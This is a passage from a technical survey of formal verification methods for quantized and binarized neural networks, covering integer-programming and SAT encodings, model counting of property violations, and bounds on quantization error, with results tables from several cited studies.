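TwinStream networks subtract one of two identical halves from the other and add a positive constant, so the property holds by construction. ACAS Xu is the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Mistry and colleagues report that the single-threaded integer program was on average 2.5 times as fast as bit-vectors on ACAS Xu, but this average excludes unsolved queries, and bit-vectors solved 35 more queries. They suspect that the optimizer got stuck in an unpromising part of the search. Running eight differently configured copies of it halved the number of unsolved queries. They did no interval analysis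 beforehand and expect that it would help.

A second comparison, with the method of Henzinger and colleagues, overstates how often the bit-vector solver timed out. It lists 82 timeouts on MNIST and 206 on Fashion-MNIST, out of 400 images each, against none for the integer program. These counts are 400 minus the 318 and 194 images that Henzinger and colleagues solved. But they checked only 391 and 264 images, so only 73 and 70 went unsolved. The integer program's mean times were lower by factors of about 16 and 9, but the median times were nearly equal, at 5.4 and 5 seconds on MNIST. The integer program's advantage is therefore on the hard images.

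The choice of solver also greatly affects running time and the number of queries solved. On the 500 vehicle collision queries, Gurobi took 46 seconds in total, excluding constraint generation. Of the two free solvers, CBC took 1,593 seconds and solved 495 queries, while GLPK took 11,588 seconds and solved 309.

### Results on PyTorch networks

Huang and colleagues tested EQV on MNIST networks quantized with PyTorch's default settings, using 100 images per network and a limit of 300 seconds per image. To show what each step contributes, they also ran the integer program once alone and once with bound propagation but no gradient search. The last three columns give the number of unsolved images.

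| Hidden layers | Permitted change | Integer program alone | With bounds | With bounds and gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 256 | 4 | 67 | 11 | 10 |
| Two of 256 | 16 | 99 | 99 | 50 |
| Two of 512 | 4 | 97 | 16 | 15 |
| Two of 512 | 16 | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| One convolutional, 4 channels | 4 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| One convolutional, 4 channels | 16 | 46 | 11 | 10 |

Bounds account for most of the improvement when the permitted change is small, because few neurons can then switch between the cases of the clamp. On the fully connected networks, gradient search matters more at large changes, where many images can be successfully attacked. But for a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and a permitted change of 12, adding bounds raised the number of unsolved images from 31 to 36.

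Increasing the number of threads to twenty improved the results by less than 10%. With 30 minutes per image, EQV proved the largest network robust on 88 of 100 images for a change of 4. For a change of 8, it proved robustness on only 16 images and left 82 undecided.

The paper also reports that EQV is much faster than QVIP. On a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and a permitted change of 4, QVIP took 11,751 seconds in total and EQV took 104, a factor of 113 (the paper's text gives the maximum speedup as 78). However, QVIP cannot model PyTorch's arithmetic, so it ran on a different network with the same layer sizes, and Huang and colleagues offer the comparison only for reference.

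QVIP's own published results are another reason for caution about EQV's speedup. On 8-bit networks with the same layer sizes, QVIP solved every task with a permitted change of 10 in under a second on average. In the EQV study, it timed out on every image with a permitted change of 8. The two studies trained and quantized their networks differently, and QVIP had 28 threads in its own tests, so the speedup probably reflects the networks and the setup as well as the encoding. EQV's closer match to PyTorch's arithmetic is a stronger advantage than its speed.

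### Searching for the largest safe change

QVIP finds the largest change per pixel, or radius, that a network can withstand on a given image by running a series of ordinary robustness checks. It does this because Zhang and colleagues found that asking the optimizer to maximize the radius directly works only for small networks. QVIP tests a radius of 1, then a starting radius, which it raises in fixed steps until a check fails. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest radius that passed and the smallest that failed. This works because a network that is robust for one radius is also robust for every smaller one.

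With a starting radius and step of 10, an image whose limit is 13 takes seven checks: 1, 10, 20, 15, 12, 13 and 14. Radii are whole numbers, so the search finds the limit exactly. The last checks are closest to the limit, where the solver is slowest. On the network with 64 hidden neurons, QVIP took about 17 minutes on average for the images it finished within the two-hour timeout.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

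Recent work has extended integer constraints to other questions about quantized networks. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixed-integer program to check whether an attacker can cause harmful behavior by flipping a few bits of the stored parameters. The method is sound and complete. Similar constraints can bound the difference between a network and its quantized version.

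Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, attribute much of the difficulty of the search to the large constant $M$, which leaves a wide gap between the integer program and its linear relaxation. They propose two techniques to improve the integer program and speed up the search. A narrower gap doesn't guarantee a faster proof, however. When they added a known family of inequalities for single neurons, the gap shrank but verification took longer, presumably because each linear program became harder to solve.

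For neural networks in general, *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) uses subproblems that branch and bound has already verified to derive cuts, which are additional inequalities that remove fractional solutions without removing any valid integer solution. *Counterexample Guided Branching* seeks a better way to choose which neuron to split next, since this choice largely determines how well a verifier scales.

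These two methods would need changes before they could give bit-precise proofs for quantized networks. In a real-valued ReLU network, splitting a neuron into its two cases makes it exactly linear, so its relaxation error disappears. In a quantized network, rounding remains after the split. Even after a split restricts the first hidden neuron of the small example to values above 0, the output can still be any integer from 1 to 8, and the solver may have to split again to determine which one.

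## One-bit networks and counting the inputs that violate a property

In a binarized network, every weight and every neuron's output is +1 or −1. Rounding this coarsely lowers accuracy, but it reduces each neuron to comparing a count with a threshold, which propositional logic can express without binary arithmetic. Existing tools can also count the solutions of a propositional formula, so a verifier can report how many inputs violate a property as well as whether any does.

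### A neuron as a threshold on a count

The product of an input and a weight is +1 if the two agree and −1 if they differ. If $a$ of a neuron's $n$ inputs agree with their weights, the weighted sum is

$$a - (n - a) = 2a - n,$$

so comparing the sum with a threshold amounts to comparing $a$ with another threshold.

Most binarized networks apply batch normalization before they take the sign, which brings in real constants. These disappear again because the sum is a whole number. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, give an example with three inputs whose weights are all +1. If $s$ is the sum of the inputs, the neuron outputs +1 when

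$$0.8\,(s - 2 + 0.37) + 2 \ge 0, \quad\text{that is, when } s \ge -0.87.$$

The sum can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, so the neuron takes a majority vote, outputting +1 exactly when at least two inputs are +1. A device that computes the normalization in floating point could give a different output if a threshold lay extremely close to a possible sum, so storing the integer threshold on the device is safer.

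In logic, the neuron's output is true if and only if at least $k$ of its $n$ inputs are true, after negating each input whose weight is −1. Kovásznai and colleagues use this kind of condition, called a cardinality constraint. If batch normalization multiplies by a negative constant, "at least" becomes "at most".

### Translating the count into clauses

Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, translate these constraints into clauses with a sequential counter. The helper variable $r_{i,j}$ is true when at least $j$ of the first $i$ terms $l_1, \dots, l_i$ are true:

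$$r_{i,j} \iff r_{i-1,j} \lor (l_i \land r_{i-1,j-1}).$$

For the majority neuron and the inputs +1, −1, +1, the first two terms make $r_{2,1}$ true and $r_{2,2}$ false. The third term then makes $r_{3,2}$ true, and this is the neuron's output. (For a negative constant, the paper seems to leave the inequality unreversed. Kovásznai and colleagues print the correct rule.)

The counter needs about $n \cdot k$ helper variables, which is about 307,000 for a neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392. Yet the formulas for a digit classifier with 500 hidden neurons averaged only 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. The network first reduces each gray pixel to one bit, and a small change in brightness can't flip most of these bits, so most inputs are probably constants in the formula.

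Narodytska and colleagues checked robustness on 200 correctly classified images per dataset, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. They also tried a split search, which looks for a possible output of the first layers and checks whether the remaining layers can turn it into a wrong answer. If those layers can't, the search excludes every first-layer output that fails for the same reason. For comparison, they ran an integer program with the solver SCIP. The last three columns give the number of images solved.

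| Dataset | Permitted change | SAT | SAT with split search | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 1 | 180 | 171 | 130 |
| Plain digits | 5 | 191 | 188 | 165 |
| Digits on photographs | 1 | 191 | 191 | 143 |
| Digits on photographs | 3 | 107 | 119 | 67 |
| Digits on photographs | 5 | 104 | 116 | 70 |

For digits on photographs, the split search proved robustness on 138 images when pixels could change by 1, but on only 4 when they could change by 5. In nearly all the other cases it solved at 5, it found an attack.

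SAT outperformed the integer program here, although integer programs have mostly outperformed bit-vector formulas on wider networks. The choice of optimizer may explain part of this, since the later studies used Gurobi. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (Lazarus and Kochenderfer, 2022) returned to integer programming with a formulation that exploits the network's structure. Lazarus and Kochenderfer compared its running time with that of verifiers for full-precision networks, using digits and an aircraft collision-avoidance controller. They concluded that the verification time saved might justify the difficulty of training binarized networks.

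### Sharing counts between neurons

Two neurons in the same layer often have identical weights on many of their inputs. The count over those inputs is the same for both, so the formula needs to compute it only once. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this to shrink the formula. If three neurons have the same weights on 100 inputs, computing the count once saves 200 of the 300 input positions. Finding the largest possible saving is NP-hard, so the paper uses a greedy search.

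Their test property covers all possible inputs, not just those near a given image. It forbids the network from giving two classes a high score at once, such as priority road sign and stop sign. The runs had a limit of 90 minutes.

| Network | Score both classes reach | Result | Separate counts | Shared counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 × 100 neurons | 18% | Violation | 2 min 16 s | 54 s |
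| Digits, 3 × 100 | 60% | Violation | Timed out | 10 min 50 s |
| Digits, 3 × 100 | 90% | Proof | 2 min 5 s | 1 min |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 | 60% | Undecided | Timed out | Timed out |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 | 95% | Proof | 31 min 25 s | 41 min 9 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 1,000 | 12% to 40% | Violation | Out of memory | About 9.5 min |

Sharing roughly halved the time in most cases but slowed the harder of the two proofs. Every result for the network with 3,000 hidden neurons was a violation rather than a proof, although Cheng and colleagues describe the method as scaling to thousands of neurons.

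### Training networks that are easy to verify

Changing the network can reduce solving time far more than improving the encoding. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed both the network and the solver.

Their solver, MiniSatCS, keeps each cardinality constraint whole instead of expanding it into clauses, and tracks how many of its terms are currently true and how many are false. For the majority neuron, once two inputs are true, the output must be true. If the output must be true and one input is false, the other two inputs must be true. This made verification more than 100 times as fast as with an unmodified SAT solver.

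Setting weights to zero removes terms from the constraints, but the position of the zeros also affects solving time. The usual method, which sets small weights to zero, left a small convolutional network with 81% zeros overall but only 16% in its first layer. Jia and Rinard instead trained an on-off switch for every weight, which gave between 83% and 92% zeros in each layer. Total sparsity and accuracy hardly changed, but the mean solving time on 40 images of digits fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds.

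For a larger network, they also penalized high thresholds during training. If a neuron tests whether at most 3 terms are true, a fourth true term determines the neuron's output, so low thresholds let the solver infer outputs early. On digits, with brightness changes of up to 0.3 permitted on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean threshold fell from 148 to 2.7 and the mean solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005 seconds. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, a penalty of the same strength lowered accuracy from 53.9% to 35.2%.

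The next table compares the larger binarized network with a real-valued network of the same architecture, using Xiao and colleagues' published results for the latter. Times are means per image and include building the formula.

| Dataset and permitted change | Binarized: proved robust | Time | Real-valued: proved robust | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 91.7% | 0.11 s | 95.6% | 0% | 157 s |
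| Digits, 0.3 | 77.6% | 0.12 s | 59.6% | 24.1% | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 30.5% | 0.18 s | 41.4% | 9.6% | 366 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 22.6% | 0.18 s | 19.8% | 5.4% | 422 s |

Jia and Rinard call the robustness comparable in most cases, which seems generous. The binarized network leads in only two rows, and in both the undecided images could more than make up the difference. The real-valued network leads in all four settings with the smaller architecture. But the speedup is far too large for differences in hardware to explain. Part of it probably comes from coarse inputs. The method can round pixels in steps of twice the permitted change, which leaves most of them with only one or two possible levels.

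Exact verification also showed that gradient attacks are unreliable on such networks. After ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the attack left 22.8% of images correctly classified, but the verifier proved only 11.1% robust. A better approximation of the gradient and training on counterexamples from the verifier brought the two figures closer, to 26.4% and 22.6%.

Verifiers built for real-valued networks need changes to handle the sign function. According to Zhang and colleagues, Amir and colleagues made such changes to Marabou, the verifier that EQV uses for its bounds.

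### From whether to how many

Suppose the majority neuron must output +1 whenever its first input is +1. The other two inputs then have four possible combinations, and the neuron outputs −1 only when both are −1, so the property fails on 1 of the 4 relevant inputs. An ordinary verifier would report this violation and stop, and would give the same verdict for a neuron that failed on 3 of the 4.

The survey *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) gives the usual argument for counting, which is that a few counterexamples are acceptable in a neural network, unlike in conventional software. Whether they are acceptable depends on the threat. An attacker who can search for violations needs only one, however rare. For random noise or sensor faults, the share of inputs that fail is the more useful number.

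Model counting, which means counting the solutions of a formula, needs more care than searching for one solution because helper variables can distort the total. For example, Baluta and colleagues encode the condition that two input variables are both true with a small sorting circuit, which adds two helper variables. The formula fixes the second helper variable but leaves the first free, so it has two solutions even though only one assignment to the input variables satisfies the condition. Their tool, NPAQ, avoids this by counting only distinct assignments to the input variables. For the count to be correct, every input that violates the property must extend to at least one solution of the formula, and every solution must contain such an input.

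### Approximate counting with parity constraints

With 96 free input bits there are about $8 \times 10^{28}$ inputs, far too many to list. NPAQ passes its formulas to ApproxMC3, which estimates the number of solutions from a small random subset of them.

To build a parity constraint, the counter selects each input variable with probability 1/2, then tosses a coin to decide whether the number of true variables among those selected must be even or odd. A given solution satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2, so each added constraint halves the expected number of solutions. The counter adds constraints until the SAT solver can list all remaining solutions. It then estimates the original total by multiplying the number of remaining solutions by 2 for each constraint.

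Suppose 1,000,000 of a network's inputs violate the property. With 14 parity constraints, about $1{,}000{,}000 / 2^{14} \approx 61$ of them should remain. If the solver finds 58, the estimate is $58 \cdot 2^{14} = 950{,}272$.

The estimate is reliable because random parity constraints treat any two solutions independently. The variance of the number that remain is therefore at most its mean $\mu$, and Chebyshev's inequality gives

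$$\Pr\bigl[\,|X - \mu| \ge c\mu\,\bigr] \le \frac{1}{c^2 \mu}.$$

With $\mu = 61$, the probability that the estimate is off by 40% or more is at most about 10%. Repeating the procedure with new constraints and taking the median makes a large error even less likely, because about half of the runs would have to be wrong in the same direction.

The user chooses an error tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. If $N$ is the true count, the reported count $r$ satisfies

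$$\Pr\left[\frac{N}{1+\varepsilon} \le r \le (1+\varepsilon)N\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more remaining solutions per run, and a smaller $\delta$ requires more runs. Baluta and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$, so each count has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. This guarantee is loose, but the actual errors were probably smaller, because tightening $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 changed the counts by at most about 10% on the three formulas they tried. For one of these formulas, the tighter setting raised the time from 16 minutes to more than 3 hours.

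### What NPAQ measured

Baluta and colleagues ran NPAQ on 1,056 formulas from 84 trained networks, which had between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. It solved 97.1% of them, each within 24 hours on one processor core. Of the 31 timeouts, 27 came from the deepest architecture. The largest formulas had about 3.5 million variables.

The robustness experiments used digit images shrunk to 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels and counted how many ways of flipping a few pixels change the network's answer. The last four columns give the share of flips that change the answer, averaged over 30 images.

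| Hidden layers | Test accuracy | Up to 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 16.0% | 21.2% | 38.7% |

The most accurate network seems to be the least robust when 5 pixels change, but NPAQ timed out on 17 of that network's 30 images in this test, so the 38.7% figure presumably covers only the other 13. Another test allowed up to 2 flipped pixels to evaluate adversarial training, which is supposed to make networks more robust. In 11 of 16 cases, the retrained network had more adversarial inputs than the original.

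These robustness counts did not need a model counter. There are only 5,051 ways to flip up to 2 of 100 pixels and about 75 million ways to flip exactly 5. A computer could get exact counts by running such a small network on all the resulting inputs, probably within minutes.

The fairness test covers a much larger input space, with networks that predict from 66 binary features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. NPAQ counted how often changing one sensitive feature changes the prediction. In the network with one hidden layer, changing "female" to "male" raised the predicted income class for 9.1% of all possible inputs and lowered it for 2.1%. In the deepest network, it raised the class for 5.8% and lowered it for 10.2%, so the direction of the bias differed between networks trained on the same data. These counts measure how often a change of gender changes the prediction, while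 the earlier test with twin students measured the largest gap that such a change could cause.

Random sampling might have been enough even here. Baluta and colleagues reject it because, as they correctly say, it needs an impractical number of samples when violations are rare, but nearly all the shares they report are at least 0.1%. By Chebyshev's inequality, about 17,000 random inputs are enough to estimate a share of 0.15% with NPAQ's default guarantee, and a small network can process that many almost instantly. Model counting becomes necessary when perhaps one input in a trillion violates the property, or when the user needs to know that none does.

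### Exact counts from decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram represents a Boolean function as a graph. Each node tests one variable and has one branch for true and one for false, every path ends in "true" or "false", and identical parts of the graph are merged. The majority neuron needs four nodes:

| Node | Inputs still needed | Share of continuations that end in "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Third input, after one +1 | 1 | 1/2 |
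| Second input, after a first input of +1 | 1 | (1 + 1/2) / 2 = 3/4 |
| Second input, after a first input of −1 | 2 | (1/2 + 0) / 2 = 1/4 |
| First input | 2 | (3/4 + 1/4) / 2 = 1/2 |

The share at each node is the average of the shares on its two branches, so a single pass from the ends to the root gives an exact count. As the second row shows, when the first input is +1, the neuron outputs +1 on 3/4 of the inputs and violates the property on the other 1/4.

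A neuron that needs $k$ of $n$ inputs takes a diagram of $k(n-k+1)$ nodes, or about 154,000 for $n = 784$ and $k = 392$. Combining the diagrams of many neurons and layers is difficult because the combined graph can become enormous. Its size also depends heavily on the order in which it tests the variables, and finding the best order is NP-hard.

Shih and colleagues built such diagrams with a learning algorithm that treats the network largely as a black box. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports that this limited them to very small networks, such as one with 64 inputs and 5 hidden neurons. The paper's tool, also called BDD4BNN, builds the diagram directly from the cardinality constraints and restricts it to a chosen input region. It handled networks with 784 inputs and up to 200 hidden neurons, and ran 5 to 1,340 times as fast as the approximate counting method behind NPAQ.

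Researchers can use a finished diagram for many queries besides the total count. Zhang and colleagues use it to count how many inputs in the region fall into each wrong class, and to find pixels that have the same value in every input assigned to a given class.

### Counting with more than one bit

The same questions apply to networks with more than one bit. For the neuron with weights 9 and −20, the property that the output is at least 2 fails on exactly one of the nine permitted input pairs. Downing and colleagues extend the counting of robustness violations to networks with several bits in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*.

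A multi-bit encoding that finds violations correctly may still miscount them. The 2-bit encoding of Kovásznai and colleagues represents a value by how many of four variables are true, and the rule that the true ones come first is optional. Without that rule, six patterns represent 0, so a counter would count an input of 0 six times. This doesn't affect a search for violations, but counting them correctly requires applying the rule to the inputs. The bit-vector encoding avoids this problem because each integer has only one bit pattern and the inputs determine every other value in the network. However, its long binary sums are likely to make counting at least as hard as verification.

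### Do the counted inputs ever occur?

The main objection to these counts is that they give every bit pattern the same weight. Almost all patterns of black and white pixels look like noise, so a count over all images is weak evidence about images of digits.

NPAQ's measurements of trojan attacks show that an attack's success rate over all possible inputs can differ greatly from its rate on test images. In a trojan attack, someone trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever the image contains a certain small pattern, the trigger. Baluta and colleagues counted how often this worked over all $2^{96}$ images containing the trigger, and compared the result with the success rate on test images stamped with it. For one network trained to answer "9", the trigger worked on 77.7% of the test images but only 0.19% of all images containing it. For another, trained to answer "5", it worked on 12.0%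 of the test images and 25.4% of all images containing it. They interpret such differences as a sign that the attack does not generalize beyond the test images. But for an attacker who wants to fool a digit reader, the relevant figure is the success rate on images of digits, which was 77.7% for the first network.

Restricting the count to the neighborhood of a real image helps, because every input in it still resembles that image. But the result still mostly describes the largest permitted change, since 95% of the ways to flip up to 5 of 100 pixels flip exactly 5. The same question arises for probabilistic certificates that a compressed network behaves like the original, such as those in *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026), whose formal definition measures the share of inputs by volume.

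Additional constraints can exclude inputs that cannot occur. The income data encodes five categories of race in 3 bits, and NPAQ excludes the three unused bit patterns. An engineer could also rule out impossible combinations of features, such as a ten-year-old with a doctorate. This works for tables of records, but it is hard to write a formula for whether an image looks like a digit.

Weighted counting replaces the equal weights with estimated probabilities. In a decision diagram, this only means taking a weighted average at each node instead of a plain one. Baluta and colleagues left weighted counting for future work. If the majority neuron's second and third inputs are each +1 with a probability of 90%, independently of each other and of the first, the property fails with a probability of 1% instead of 25%. But if those two inputs always have the same value, as neighboring pixels often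 do, it fails with a probability of 10%. Treating the inputs as independent can therefore make the estimated failure probability wrong by a factor of ten, even when the probabilities for each input are correct.

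## Bounding the difference between a network and its quantized version

A quantization error bound is a limit on how much quantization can change any of a network's outputs. If a team has already verified the original network and can prove that this bound is small, it can carry many of its earlier results over to the quantized network instead of starting again.

Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, define it over a region of inputs. Let $f$ be the original network and $\hat f$ the quantized one, with its integer outputs translated back into real numbers. The number $\varepsilon$ is a quantization error bound if

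$$|\hat f_j(\hat x) - f_j(x)| < \varepsilon$$

for every output $j$ and every integer input $\hat x$ in the region, where $x$ is the real input that $\hat x$ stands for. Pixels are integers to begin with, so for images this covers every input in the region. If the input is a sensor reading that the device has to round, the effect of that rounding comes on top of the bound.

### Why subtracting two ranges fails

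The simplest way to get a bound is to compute the range of each network's output and subtract one range from the other. Suppose an input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and quantization changes its weight from 0.30 to 0.25. The product changes by $-0.05x$, which lies between −0.05 and 0. Subtracting the ranges gives −0.30 to 0.25, an interval eleven times as wide. The difference could reach −0.30 only if the original network received an input of 1 while the quantized one received 0.

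The remedy is to compute the difference itself, layer by layer. If $w$ and $x$ are a weight and its input in the original network, and $\tilde w$ and $\tilde x$ are their quantized counterparts, then

$$\tilde w \tilde x - w x = \tilde w(\tilde x - x) + (\tilde w - w)x.$$

The first term is the difference carried over from the previous layer, and the second is what the changed weight adds. In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is $-0.05x$.

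Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) introduced this approach for neural networks in *ReluDiff*. They first tried to prove with existing verifiers that two identical networks always give the same output. DeepPoly could not prove it, and ReluVal timed out after several hours. ReluDiff proved it in less than a second, because every term in the formula above is 0 for identical networks.

### ReluDiff and NeuroDiff

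A ReLU complicates the calculation because it may be on in one network and off in the other. Over a given region, each ReLU is always on, always off or undecided, so a ReLU and its counterpart in the other network have nine possible combinations. ReluDiff has a rule for each combination. For instance, if both are always on, the difference passes through unchanged. When the final interval is too wide, ReluDiff splits the input region in two and repeats the analysis on each half. It chooses which input to split by estimating how strongly each one affects the difference.

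The tests used 49 networks whose weights Paulsen and colleagues had reduced from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point, a milder change than converting them to 8-bit integers. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 error bounds, while the other two tools each proved at most 413.

For many undecided neurons, ReluDiff replaces the difference with a fixed interval, and from then on the analysis no longer knows how that difference depends on the inputs. Paulsen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, keep some of this information. They bound the difference with linear functions instead of constants. They also give some hidden neurons' differences a symbol of their own, so that if the same difference enters a later sum with opposite signs, it can partly cancel. Their small example rounds every weight to a whole number:

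| Method | Proved range of the difference |
|---|---|
| Subtracting the two output ranges | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, linear bounds only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, linear bounds and new symbols | −1.65 to 1.18 |

On larger networks NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times as fast as ReluDiff and up to 5 times as accurate.

Both tools assume that only the weights change. A device that also rounds its activations adds an error at every neuron, and neither tool accounts for it.

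### Carrying the difference through a fully quantized network

QEBVerif handles rounded activations as well. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate it on a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.2x_1 - 0.2x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.7x_1 + 0.8x_2), \quad y = 0.3h_1 + 0.7h_2.$$

With 2 fractional bits, the weights become 1.25 and −0.25 for the first hidden neuron, −0.75 and 0.75 for the second, and 0.25 and 0.75 for the output. The hidden values also have 2 fractional bits. Inputs are integers from 0 to 15, which represent multiples of 1/15 in the original network and multiples of 1/16 in the quantized one.

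If each input may vary by up to 1 around (9, 6), the largest error is 0.067. Without rounded activations it would be only 0.044, so a tool that considers only the weights could prove a bound of 0.05 that the device violates. The 0.067 figure assumes that ties round up. At (9, 5), the first hidden neuron's value before rounding is exactly 2.5 steps. A device that rounds this to the even neighbor, 2, has an error of 0.071 there, so a bound of 0.07 holds only for the device that rounds ties up.

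Now let each input vary by 3. The real inputs then run from 0.4 to 0.8 and from 0.2 to 0.6. The two ways of reading an integer $\hat x$ already differ by $-\hat x/240$, which gives input differences $d_1$ from −0.05 to −0.025 and $d_2$ from −0.0375 to −0.0125. For the first hidden neuron, the difference before the activation is

$$1.25d_1 - 0.25d_2 + 0.05x_1 - 0.05x_2 \pm 0.125.$$

The last term is half the rounding step of 1/4, the most that rounding to nearest can change a value. The result lies between −0.194 and 0.133, and rounding accounts for about three quarters of the width of this interval. The second hidden neuron's difference lies between −0.204 and 0.123.

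The next step is the activation, where a quantized neuron has an upper limit as well as a lower one. It can therefore be in six states, compared with the original neuron's three: always at the lower limit, always at the upper limit, always between them, or crossing the lower limit, the upper limit or both. Pairing the two neurons' states gives 18 combinations.

Most of the rules follow from simple algebra. Let $v$ be the original neuron's value before the activation, $d$ the difference, and $t$ the upper clamp. If the original neuron is always on and the quantized one may drop below 0 but never exceeds $t$, the new difference is

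$$\max(v + d,\ 0) - v = \max(d,\ -v).$$

The lower bound of the new difference has to use the largest possible $v$. If $v$ is between 1 and 3 and $d$ can be as low as −2.5, the new difference can be as low as −1 when $v$ is 1, but −2.5 when $v$ is 3. If the quantized neuron may exceed $t$ but never drops below 0, the new difference is $\min(d, t - v)$.

In the example, the first hidden neuron is always on in both networks and never reaches the clamp, so its difference stays the same. The second may be on or off in either network. Its output in the original network is at most 0.2, so the difference can't be lower than −0.2, a slightly tighter bound than −0.204. The output layer has no activation, and the analysis bounds its difference between −0.245 and 0.118.

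### The symbolic variant

Adding a fixed rounding interval at every neuron makes the bounds loose after several layers. QEBVerif's symbolic variant, which builds on DeepPoly, instead bounds each neuron in both networks from above and below by linear functions of the inputs. It subtracts these functions before substituting the input ranges, so terms in the same input partly cancel. Each rounding still adds half a step to the upper bound and subtracts half a step from the lower bound, and the upper clamp has its own pair of linear bounds.

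The small network has only 49 possible inputs in this region, few enough to run them all and compare the bounds with the true errors:

| Method | Lowest difference | Highest difference | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the two output ranges | −0.264 | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| Difference intervals | −0.245 | 0.118 | 0.245 |
| Symbolic variant | −0.197 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Overlap of the last two | −0.197 | 0.118 | 0.197 |
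| Running all 49 inputs | −0.152 | 0.002 | 0.152 |

The symbolic result is better here because $\varepsilon$ limits the absolute difference, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as the looser of the two because its interval is wider. Both intervals are sound, so their intersection is also sound, and a verifier that has time to run both variants should use it.

### The exact stage

If the first stage can't prove the bound, QEBVerif writes both networks as one mixed-integer program with shared inputs. The constraints for rounding and clamping are of the kind already used to verify a single quantized network. What remains is to require that the output difference $d$ is at least $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. Linear constraints can't express this directly, so the program adds a variable $\eta = \max(d, 0)$, which takes one yes-or-no variable, and requires

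$$2\eta - d \ge \varepsilon.$$

The left side is the absolute value of $d$. If $d$ is −3, for example, $\eta$ is 0 and the left side is 3. A solution is an input on which the error reaches $\varepsilon$. QEBVerif can also add the hidden neurons' difference intervals from the first stage as constraints. These constraints exclude no real behavior but can help the optimizer discard branches earlier.

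Running this stage with several values of $\varepsilon$ brackets the smallest valid bound. Zhang and colleagues did so for a digit classifier with 100 hidden neurons, using nine values from 0.5 to 5. The 8-bit version had smaller errors than the 4-bit version and was more robust. Zhang and colleagues suspect a general connection between error and robustness, but two versions of one network are weak evidence.

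### How many tasks each stage decides

The main test had 2,700 tasks, each consisting of a network, a region and a proposed bound. It covered one ACAS Xu network and four digit classifiers with up to two hidden layers of 512 neurons, each quantized to 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits. The time limit was one hour per task.

| Method | Tasks decided | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic variant alone | 1,625 | 60.19% |
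| Followed by the exact stage | 2,313 | 85.67% |
| Exact stage with difference intervals added | 2,392 | 88.59% |

The first row contains only proofs, while the exact stage can also refute a bound. The extra constraints helped with 79 more tasks overall, but did not speed up every one.

In a separate test of the first stage, pixels could change by 3 brightness levels out of 255. Each classifier had 150 tasks, with each of 30 images tested against proposed bounds of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The next table gives the average width of the proved interval at 8 bits, with the number of tasks proved in brackets.

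| Hidden layers | Subtracting ranges | Difference intervals | Symbolic variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 | 7.95 (64) | 0.89 (135) | 1.02 (136) |
| Two of 100 | 24.58 (0) | 5.99 (66) | 2.14 (108) |
| Three of 100 | 55.42 (0) | 40.84 (0) | 3.48 (86) |
| Two of 512 | 32.43 (1) | 8.99 (50) | 2.39 (128) |
| Four of 1,024 | 226.1 (0) | 226.1 (0) | 6.20 (27) |

Depth loosens the bounds more than width does. A network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons had looser bounds than one with two hidden layers of 512, even though the second has more than three times as many hidden neurons. On the largest network, the symbolic variant took about four and a half minutes per task.

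At very low precision, the symbolic variant can do worse than plain subtraction. On the ACAS Xu network at 4 bits, with a radius of 3, its intervals averaged 145.7 in width, compared with 0.70 for subtraction. It proved none of the 25 tasks, while subtraction proved 15. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors, which are large at 4 bits and grow from layer to layer. Plain subtraction avoids this problem because the number format limits the range of each quantized neuron.

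### Zonotopes

Debbas and colleagues replace QEBVerif's first stage with a different shape, the zonotope. A zonotope describes each value as a center plus multiples of noise symbols, which are unknowns between −1 and 1. If the inputs of the neuron with weights 9 and −20 vary by 1 around 10 and 2, they are $10 + e_1$ and $2 + e_2$, and the weighted sum is

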